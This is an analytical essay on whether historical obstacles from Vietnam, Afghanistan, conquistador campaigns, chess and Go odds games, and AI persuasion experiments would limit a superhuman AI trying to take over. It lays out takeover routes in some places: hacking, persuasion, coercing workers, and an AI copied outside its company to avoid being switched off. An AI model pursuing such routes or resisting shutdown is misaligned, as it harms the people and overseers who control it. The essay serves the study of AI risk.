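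Organisations can be worse at being unpredictable because routine saves them work. In December 1972, American B-52s bombed the Hanoi area on three successive nights using similar routes, altitudes and timings. On the third night, North Vietnam's air defences shot down six, and the planners then varied their tactics. Soviet diplomats and spies used a cipher that is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the key twice. During the Second World War, their suppliers duplicated some pages, which let American codebreakers read parts of many messages.

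A superhuman strategist could probably find many patterns like these with enough data. If a driver follows a habit on 60% of days, 25 days of observation would not reveal it with much confidence, because a fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 25 tosses about 21% of the time. Observing for 100 days would give stronger evidence, because a fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses only about 3% of the time. An enemy who knew that the AI was looking for patterns could also create one and then break it on the day that mattered.

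The weaker side can often randomise easily. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles airport have used software to vary where they set up checkpoints. But tossing a coin to choose between two roads protects a driver only if both roads are usable, and it does not help if guerrillas discover a bridge that both roads cross. A smarter opponent may gain more by finding an option the other side has not considered than by guessing better.

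### Friction

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought Napoleon, wrote in *On War* (1832) that everything in war is simple but the simplest thing is difficult. He attributed this to friction, the accidents, delays, errors and uncertainty that separate real war from war on paper. He gave the example of a traveller who expects an easy last few hours on the road, but finds no fresh horses, hilly country and bad roads, and is glad to reach any lodging. An army contains thousands of people who can each cause such delays.

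In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen connected Clausewitz's view of war to modern mathematics. In a nonlinear system, a small cause can have a large effect, and analysts cannot understand the whole by studying the parts separately and adding up the results. Clausewitz had compared the theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, and Beyerchen pointed out that a pendulum swinging over three magnets is a chaotic system.

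If war is like that pendulum, no staff can calculate a campaign in advance. A person can still guide the pendulum to any magnet by hand, but this is harder in war because the enemy has a hand on it too.

Barry Watts, a former US Air Force officer, argued in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996) that technology would never remove friction in war, because friction comes partly from human limitations, partly from information that nobody has, and partly from the nonlinearity that Beyerchen described. He thought the important thing was to have less friction than the enemy. The Gulf War of 1991 fits his view. The American-led coalition struggled with bad weather and had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the Iraqi army could barely communicate or move and lost quickly.

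Watts's view partly supports both sides of the dispute about AI. An AI with its own machines would avoid fatigue and fear, but it would still lack some information, and small events could have large effects. It therefore could not plan a war in exact detail beforehand, but it could win by handling these problems better than its opponents.

John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who devised the OODA loop, also thought in relative terms. Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* describes how American F-86 fighters in Korea shot down 3.7 aircraft for each one they lost, although the enemy's MiG-15 climbed and turned better. Boyd explained this by saying that F-86 pilots could see more from their cockpits and so decided faster. Many American pilots were also more experienced. The article notes that Boyd's theory came from one man flying one aircraft and was much harder to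 apply to an army of a hundred thousand.

### Seeing the whole battlefield

In the 1990s some American officers hoped to eliminate most of this uncertainty. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promoted "dominant battlespace knowledge". He imagined commanders who could see almost everything of military importance in an area 200 miles square, day or night, in any weather.

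Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski's 1998 concept of "network-centric warfare" followed a similar idea. It was modelled on Wal-Mart, which shared till data with its suppliers as customers paid. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, headquarters received more information than they could use. Unlike till records, reports from a war are often duplicated, ambiguous or contradictory. The Hudson Institute thinks AI can now process such data. That would remove one obstacle, but it would not supply facts the sensors never collected.

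The American military tested some of its new ideas in the summer of 2002 in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, some in the field and others in computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the "Red" side, a state in the Persian Gulf. He avoided radio, which the "Blue" side could intercept, and sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he struck first with missiles and small boats and sank sixteen ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

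The organisers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted what Red could do, for example by ordering it to leave some air-defence equipment in the open where Blue could destroy it. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander and complained that the organisers had scripted the exercise so that Blue would win.

The organisers replied that the exercise was an experiment with many parts, not a contest. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings and other operations, and stopping after Red's attack would have wasted their time. Defenders of the exercise also argued that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and modelled their defences poorly. These are good reasons not to treat the loss of sixteen ships as a forecast of a real battle. They are weaker support for Blue's later victory, which was nearly meaningless because of the restrictions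 on Red.

Van Riper's attack is evidence that an information advantage can fail against a cleverer commander, since Blue had the better sensors and Red arguably had the better strategist. It is weaker evidence that superior intelligence does not help, although people sometimes cite it for that claim. A superhuman AI might be more like Van Riper than like Blue's headquarters.

### Where correction fails

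Adjusting is often impossible in war, although Millner's advice to policymakers, as summarized by the American Economic Association, includes remembering that "you can always adjust".

Feedback can be too slow. If the governor in the earlier example corrects the province's drift every week but his reports are three weeks old, the deviation can again reach 15. Because tours in Vietnam were short, an officer could go home before finding out whether his policy had made a district safer. His successor then had to work out which of the changes made since then had caused the result.

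Other decisions are hard to undo. In May 2003 the American administration in Iraq dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs. It soon began to build a new army, but by then some of the former soldiers had joined the insurgency. When information is wrong, acting fast makes such mistakes more likely. During the invasion of Iraq, the operators of an American Patriot missile battery had seconds to decide, followed their automated system and shot down an American fighter. In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet officer correctly judged that a computer warning of American nuclear missiles was false. If the Soviet Union had launched missiles in response, it could not have undone the mistake.

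The enemy also makes corrections. Millner and Heyen assume that the world does not react to the decision-maker, and they warn that their conclusions apply less to anyone powerful enough to change the conditions being forecast. A guerrilla leader watches the army, changes his methods and feeds it false reports, so the army may be correcting for a situation that he has invented. The side that learns faster should usually gain from this contest, which favours a superhuman AI if it can get accurate reports.

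But an AI cannot speed up everything it needs to learn from. It could read every report from a province in seconds and quickly revise its plan, but it would have to wait until after the harvest to find out whether the farmers would pay their taxes.

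## Whether human adversaries are too alike in intelligence

Some of those who worry about AI set the military record aside because all the strategists in these examples were human. They argue that the two sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan differed enormously in information, money and equipment but hardly at all in intelligence. Similarly, among basketball players who are all about two metres tall, height would barely affect scoring, but that would not mean a team of children could beat them.

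If this objection is right, premise 3 of the argument from lost wars fails, because an obstacle that stopped people might not stop something far more intelligent. But the objection gives no reason to think that a superhuman AI would overcome the obstacle.

### A narrow band on a long scale

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the objection in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He draws intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continuing far to the right. People usually picture a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky puts those two close together because their brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. Slate Star Codex lists other measures that supposedly give the same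 picture, including the number of neurons and performance on various tasks. Bostrom makes a related comparison in *Superintelligence*, noting that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

But anatomy is a poor guide to what a mind can do. Einstein's brain weighed slightly less than the average man's. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so Yudkowsky's reasoning would put the mouse close to Einstein too. When Yudkowsky showed his line to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter said that Einstein should be far off to the right. He may have been thinking of Einstein's achievements, which most people could not have matched in any number of lifetimes.

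Intelligence may also not fit on a single scale. Young chimpanzees have beaten university students at remembering where numbers flashed on a screen, although the students had practised much less. An AI could likewise be much better than people at planning troop movements and worse at winning over a village elder. But this unevenness would protect human opponents only if the AI were worse at something that mattered in the war. An AI that was better at everything a war requires would be just as dangerous even if no single number could express its ability.

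### Chimpanzees and culture

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that a large enough gap in intelligence gives the smarter side complete control. People decide where chimpanzees may live, and no chimpanzee plan could change that. But one person without tools would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge built up over generations, and less to individual intelligence. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived well there and ate nardoo, a fern. Burke and Wills tried to live on it too, but they did not know how to prepare it safely, and both died.

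Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children the same tests. The two groups did about equally well on space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others. A forum commenter, bob unwin9, made a similar point in reply to Yudkowsky, saying that Einstein and the village idiot both learned to speak without formal lessons, but that the best reasoning may depend on skills a culture took a long time to develop.

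If Henrich is right, being somewhat better at learning from others eventually made an enormous difference, but only after many thousands of years. The chimpanzee comparison would then be a poor forecast of what a clever machine could do in its first year. But an AI trained on human writing might not need so long, because it starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, and its copies could share a new discovery within seconds.

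Superior intelligence does not always give people quick control of animals either. In 1932 Australian soldiers with two machine guns tried to reduce the roughly 20,000 emus that were damaging farms in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups, and the soldiers gave up after claiming fewer than a thousand kills. Paying local hunters a bounty worked much better two years later. People's greater intelligence helped them find a better method, even though it had not made the first one work.

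### The intelligence of an organisation

Another reply is that the two sides in the lost wars were not equally intelligent. The United States had thousands of analysts, engineers and planners working on Vietnam with the help of computers, and no guerrilla movement could match that amount of thinking. If an organisation's intelligence is the combined ability of its people and machines, the United States was much more intelligent than its opponent and still lost.

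Yudkowsky's writing gives this reply some support. To help readers imagine a superintelligence, he once described a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades. If a large group of people can stand in for a superintelligence, the Pentagon should be a partial stand-in too.

However, large groups often waste most of their members' ability. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a four-month game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The voters played far better than most of them could have alone, but another 50,000 equally skilled voters would probably not have changed the result. In Vietnam, the American services and agencies were not even trying to think as one player. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective goes further and argues that political systems respond to new threats with much less sophistication than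 an individual would.

The two sides in these wars differed in how much analysis they did, but perhaps not in the quality of the best plan that anyone on each side could think of. The insurgents were organisations too, and North Vietnam was a state with a general staff and Soviet and Chinese support.

### Chess with missing pieces

Games make it possible to measure how much a gap in skill affects results. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is D points higher than an opponent's should on average score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 50% for equal players, 76% with a lead of 200 points, 91% with a lead of 400, and 99% with a lead of 800.

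Human skill varies widely, at least in chess. When Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had a rating of about 2850, the chess program Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of about 3550. A casual player might have a rating of 1100. Carlsen was about 700 points below the program but 1,750 points above the casual player. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly from playing other programs. Much of the human range also comes from practice rather than native ability, though generals and guerrillas differ in how much practice they have had too.

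A player rated 1100 should score about one point in 1.3 million games against Stockfish 14. An amateur of about that strength played the engine with some of its pieces removed. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and about half when it had no bishops. When it lacked only a rook, he needed about 50 games to win one. He concluded that a player with a large enough advantage in resources can beat a much more intelligent opponent.

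That must be true of *some* advantage, but Stockfish gives a misleading idea of how large the advantage has to be. It assumes the opponent will find the best replies, so it doesn't look for traps that only a weak player would fall into. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a program trained to play with missing pieces. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the program learned by playing against networks that imitate human players. By late 2025, a person needed to be nearly an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against Leela playing without its queen.

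That estimate comes from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also reports a stricter test. Strong players with an average rating of 2166 played 31 slow games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on one automatic measure of accuracy. Leela also started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, in games of a few minutes, and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

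People do far better when they have time to think. Leela's developers estimate that in slow games, an extra rook makes an even match for a player rated about 2400, and an extra knight does so for one rated about 2600. If so, the very best players should still beat Leela in a slow game when they have an extra knight.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later challenge in which Leela played without its queen while its opponents gave up only a knight. The organiser offered $300 to the first strong player with a winning score over 30 fast games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Leela often blocked the position so that its opponents could not easily use their extra material, and beating it generally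 took more than 70 moves.

All of these figures come from people who develop or admire the program. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that ordinary online results overstate its strength, because people who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder handicap. This is less of a problem for the organised events.

The games show that skill can make up for missing material, but how much is hard to predict. The amount depends on how long the weaker player has to think and whether the stronger player has trained to play with less material. Anyone who concluded from the amateur's games that an extra queen was a safe lead would have been badly wrong two years later.

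### Beating a superhuman Go program

Weaker players can also win by finding a blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the stones.

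The attacker played badly in other ways, and amateurs could beat it. But the attacker beat KataGo, which beats amateurs, so no single scale of ability can put the three in order. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

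*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first was to train KataGo on examples of the ring attack, after which the original attacker never won. But when the attacker was trained further, with 8% of the computing power used for the repair, it won 92% of games. The second was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. A new attacker still won 81% of games against the resulting program, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much before each move. A different attacker won 42% even when the program searched much more deeply. The third was to build a program with a different kind of neural network. That program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

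In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, KataGo's developer explained that such rings are rare when the program plays against itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. For the same reason, a strategist could have blind spots in wars it has never seen.

The attacks on KataGo are strong evidence that a much weaker opponent can beat a superhuman one. But the attackers had a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could lose to it thousands of times without harm. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of KataGo's many human users had exploited the weakness in the three years before the attacks. Guerrillas fighting an AI strategist would probably need a stolen copy to practise on, or a lot of luck. An AI with a broader understanding might also notice the danger, as human players easily do once somebody points it out.

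### What a board game leaves out

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, uses games to argue that intelligence often matters less than other advantages. He argues that even a superintelligence would lose at chess if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies simultaneously, he thinks a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late would probably lose consistently to great human players. He adds that luck and resources tend to matter more as games get more complex. He also imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat all of humanity, and claims that no strategy could win it consistently.

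Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns. He did not test his guess about the 30 seconds, and Leela's results are a reason to distrust such guesses. His last game also treats humanity as a single player with one army, which it has never been.

Chess leaves out a lot that would help a more intelligent side in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, and neither can invent new pieces or win over the opponent's. But chess programs also have advantages that a strategist would lack. They learn from millions of games with fixed rules, while nobody can practise conquering a country that many times. A chess game also ends at checkmate, whereas the Americans still had to find somebody to govern Afghanistan after the Taliban fell.

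### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Small forces have sometimes conquered large societies by exploiting their divisions. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

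Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, thinks conquerors such as Cortés had somewhat better technology than their opponents and, from experience, more skill in strategy and diplomacy. He infers that an AI might take over without miraculous technology if it were about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his. Cortés also knew very little about Mexico when he landed, so the worse-informed side won that war.

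Historians give a lot of weight to local allies and disease in explaining the Spanish conquests. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires alongside the invaders' boldness, guns and horses. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. His main allies, the Tlaxcalans, had their own quarrel with the Aztecs and could reasonably have thought they were using him. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military strategy for the city's fall. In Peru, smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. Their deaths led to a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons.

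Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too and played no part in Albuquerque's victories. Even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. But an army whose commanders have just died may lose much more than 90% of its strength.

Kokotajlo also thinks the conquistadors failed too rarely for luck to explain their record, but some of their failures were serious. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513.

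Anyone who dismisses the Afghan war as evidence about intelligence because both sides were human should dismiss these conquests too. They better support a narrower claim, that a conqueror can win without starting with most of the resources if he finds allies among his enemies' subjects. An AI that was good at persuading people might find such allies too. The conquests also brought lasting control, but Spain took decades to put down resistance in Peru, and the Spaniards settled there and in their other conquests instead of trying to leave.

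### From small gaps to large ones

Suppose historians found that the side with the slightly more intelligent leader wins 55% of wars. If the chess rating formula applied to war, that win rate would correspond to a lead of about 35 points. A leader with 20 times that advantage would be about 700 points ahead and should win 98% of the time.

But suppose luck decides half of all wars and skill decides the rest. A 55% win rate would then mean that the more intelligent leader wins 60% of the wars that skill decides and half of the others. However large the gap in intelligence became, that leader could never win more than 75% of all wars. Evidence from small gaps is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one is true.

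Wars between adversaries of similar intelligence also cannot rule out a sudden jump in the advantage that greater intelligence brings. A somewhat better strategist might gain little until it was able enough to find something new, as physicists did when they worked out how to build a nuclear weapon. If the advantage jumps like this, lost wars are poor evidence about a superhuman AI. Experience with weaker AI systems is poor evidence too, since each could look easy to contain until a more capable one proved hard to contain.

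If returns to intelligence level off within the human range, a superhuman strategist would face roughly the same limit as the best generals and would have to gain power mainly by acquiring resources. Governments could then protect themselves by keeping weapons, factories and money out of its control. If returns level off only far above the human range, the AI might win easily before reaching the limit. Even then, the gap between the AI and its opponents could be small if, as Barak and Edelman expect, the opponents had capable AI tools.

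Returns to intelligence probably also differ between tasks. They may keep rising in codebreaking, as they do in chess, but level off early in winning a village's loyalty.

The lost wars are therefore most useful as evidence about obstacles that did not depend on who was planning. A much more intelligent strategist might have seen in 1965 that counting bodies was a poor way to measure progress, so the American failure to see it is little evidence about AI. But the generals in Saigon would have been just as afraid of a coup if an AI had been advising Washington.

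## Whether an AI would need to win wars of this kind

The generals in Saigon could frustrate Washington because it needed their help to establish a government that the South Vietnamese would accept and that would last after the Americans left. A superhuman AI might want something different, in which case the generals' fear of a coup would not hinder it.

### The aim and the restraint

In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States was trying to make people in another country support a new order. In Sullivan's data, this is the aim that major powers most often fail to achieve.

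The United States also limited what it would do to succeed. President Johnson kept ground troops out of North Vietnam, largely because he feared China would intervene as it had in Korea. The Taliban's leaders lived in Pakistan, which no president was willing to invade. In 2009 the American commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses to reduce civilian deaths. When President Obama sent more troops that December, he announced that they would start leaving in July 2011.

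Dropping the restraint would probably not have been enough. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 with much less restraint. Soviet forces bombed villages and drove millions of people abroad, and hundreds of thousands of civilians died. The government they supported still fell three years after they left. Their violence emptied some rural districts but did not make the remaining Afghans accept the rulers in Kabul.

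An AI with no scruples would therefore meet the same obstacle if it had the same aim. (It might at least be more determined than the great powers in Mack's theory, if it were fighting for its own survival.)

### Other ways to gain power

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists abilities that Bostrom thinks could make an AI powerful: designing better AI, hacking into software all over the world, manipulating people, making a fortune, and planning so well that nobody notices in time to stop it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds that a group of people might use AI to seize power from everyone else, or that AI might make the world too complicated for people to influence. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence more slowly, as machines replace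 them at work and in making decisions, even if no AI is trying to take over.

These routes depend on people in different ways.

| Route | Whose help it needs | Does a population have to accept the AI's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing weapons or other technology | People or machines to build and test them | No |
| Getting rich | Customers, suppliers, and courts that protect its property | No, but many people must choose to trade with it |
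| Persuasion | The people it persuades | Yes, or at least those whose decisions matter |
| Taking over machines and networks | People or machines to keep them running | No |
| Force without restraint | Soldiers or armed machines, and their suppliers | No |
| Gradually replacing people | Companies and governments that choose to use AI | No, but people must not object strongly enough to stop it |

Persuasion is the only route to power that directly requires what the Americans could not get in Vietnam. But every route needs somebody's help until machines can do the work. An AI that gained power by another route might also want people to obey its laws and pay its taxes, and it would then have much the same problem as the Americans.

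### Permits, prototypes and killer robots

In a passage quoted by AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question about AI is how much power it has to change its surroundings, not how intelligent it is. They add in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a law requiring a person to approve every drug trial would apply however clever the AI that designed the drug was. But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that these limits *should* be external, which makes their claim partly a recommendation, and people can repeal a law or stop enforcing it.

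In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a chess program can calculate the consequences of a move, but generals and inventors have to try things and see what happens. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for his light bulb. Lee expects a new superweapon to require years of such testing, expensive machinery, and many human helpers who would want to know what they were making. He also expects the necessary knowledge to stay scattered, with arms manufacturers unlikely to teach a rogue AI how to make weapons.

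Bostrom had imagined an AI conquering the world with swarms of tiny robots, so Lee asked him about all this testing. Bostrom answered that a more intelligent designer could look for designs that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Lee also told readers of Understanding AI that simulations cannot replace all testing. For example, a rocket that flies in simulation may fail in reality because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part. One reader replied that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time, even when the design is new. Skyscrapers are an easier case, though, because engineers have more than a century of experience with steel frames and none with swarms of tiny robots.

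In another exchange with readers of Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI that has a trillion dollars, can do the work of a million people and wants to build an army of killer robots. Almost any large factory in a rich country needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will realise what they are building, and some will report it. If the AI moves to an uninhabited island, it must first build a port, and the deliveries will attract attention. Small secret workshops could make light weapons, but not everything needed for a world war.

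Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he has not. His story also depends on the AI having to hide. If a government had asked it to build the robots, the AI would already have the permits.

### How many people an AI needs

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems with their own mines, factories, power plants and robots could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

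Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going. Lee stresses that much of what these people know is not written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because it would be profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee also thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones and that robots break down too often, while Cotra suspects that robots mainly lack good enough brains. A superhuman AI could provide the brains, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build more reliable robots.

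Electricity probably gives people their quickest leverage over an AI. Grid operators constantly match supply to demand, and other workers fuel and repair power stations. If they all stopped work, much of the grid could fail within days. An AI that killed these workers while it still depended on them might soon lose its electricity. It might survive on solar panels and salvaged chips if it needed little computing power, but it would have far fewer resources.

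However, needing people's work is different from needing their loyalty. Germany took a large share of France's output during the occupation of 1940 to 1944, although most French people did not want German rule. Most railway workers kept the trains running because they needed their wages and feared punishment, though some sabotaged the lines, especially around the Allied landings in 1944. The Americans could also hire Afghans easily, but had much more trouble finding ones who would risk their lives for the government in Kabul. An AI that only needed power-station staff to keep working would have an easier task than the Americans did, although it would need some way to pay or threaten them.

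The task would become even easier as the AI needed fewer workers. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on those it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society by telling people what to do through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would not put up with it.

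### If people hand over control

The AI Futures Project thinks these barriers will matter much less, because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to become far more capable. It also argues that the most eager users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. It concedes that robots and factories will take longer, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy.

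This is a good answer to Lee's story of the secret robot factory, because an AI does not need to hide if people are eager to give it work. But the figures measure how many people use AI, not how much control they have given up. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can ignore it. An army that uses AI to write reports can go back to writing them itself, but it might be much harder for an army of AI-controlled robots to stop relying on AI.

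Lee partly agrees. He told readers of Understanding AI that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure. He and AI Futures Project therefore disagree more about whether people can be sensible enough to avoid such a handover than about what would happen after it.

Such a handover would also remove a check on rulers. *Liberty by Design* observes that governments and armies now fail if people leave them, and that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. Machines might not leave or refuse. According to *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, people would have no way to withdraw their consent once AI did the work, watched everybody and fought the civil wars. In both pieces the danger comes from the few humans who might command the machines, so it does not depend on an AI having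 aims of its own.

In a world like that, an AI ruler that wanted only land or minerals would avoid most of the obstacles that defeated the Americans. It could use machines instead of an allied army, and it would not need a villager to identify the rebels if it was willing to destroy the whole village. But it would still have to defeat anyone who could fight back, perhaps with AI of their own. Sullivan found that strong powers have a much better record at that kind of task, but they started with stronger forces, which an AI might not have.

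### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is the route most like the political task in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI Futures Project replies that someone who had only met the people of one village could not have imagined Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs, so we should not assume that the best persuader we have seen is the best possible. This is a reason to be unsure where the limit is, but it does not show that the limit is far above the best human persuaders.

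Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive AI and skilled people were in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

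Ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. After practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI in that experiment.

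The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

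In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

These results count against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy need not be against your interests, and someone who gives 21 pence to charity may be glad to have done it. A proper test would involve, for example, persuading people to give their savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would allow that.

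Narayanan and Kapoor also meant to compare AI with people who had simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped everyone from copying and pasting, to keep out text written by AI, so canvassers could not use a file of prepared paragraphs. Such a file might have narrowed the gap, since speed mattered so much. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computing speed gives AI no decisive advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess, but in these persuasive conversations speed apparently gave AI most of its advantage.

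Lee has another reason for doubt. He wrote in Understanding AI that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and can meet face to face, and that an AI starts with neither advantage. The experiments show that an AI can manage without them when its rivals are also strangers typing messages, but not that it could beat a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep. An Afghan commander's uncle would probably have been better than a chatbot at persuading him to surrender to the Taliban, though an AI might get around this by first persuading the uncle to talk to him.

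Most of the AI's effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

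Persuasion that fades may therefore be more useful for taking power than for keeping it. A commander who surrenders his base cannot take it back if he changes his mind a few days later. An engineer might copy an AI to a computer outside its company after only a moment of misplaced sympathy. But a government needs people to keep cooperating, for example by paying their taxes every year.

An AI could try to sustain the effect by talking to everyone repeatedly. Fourteen minutes a month with each of a million people would occupy about 1,500 full-time canvassers, but an AI could hold all the conversations at once. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The participants were also volunteers who were paid to talk, whereas villagers could refuse or could also listen to a rival AI. And a villager who keeps quiet because the rebels would kill him is right about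 the danger, so the AI would have to protect him to change his mind.

### Which goals, and when

The lost wars are most relevant to an AI that wants people to give a government their lasting support. They would be relevant even if the AI had all the robots it needed, because robots can't make people loyal. They are also relevant to an AI that advises a human government with this aim, which is the case closest to the American position in Vietnam.

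These defeats are less relevant to an AI that wants only resources, or to make sure nobody can switch it off. While it still needed tens of millions of workers, it would have to keep them working and avoid alarming them into acting together. German-occupied France is a better comparison for this stage than Afghanistan, and a less comforting one, since the occupation ended because Allied armies arrived, not because French workers stopped cooperating. If the AI needed only a few thousand workers, even a strike by most of the population might not stop it.

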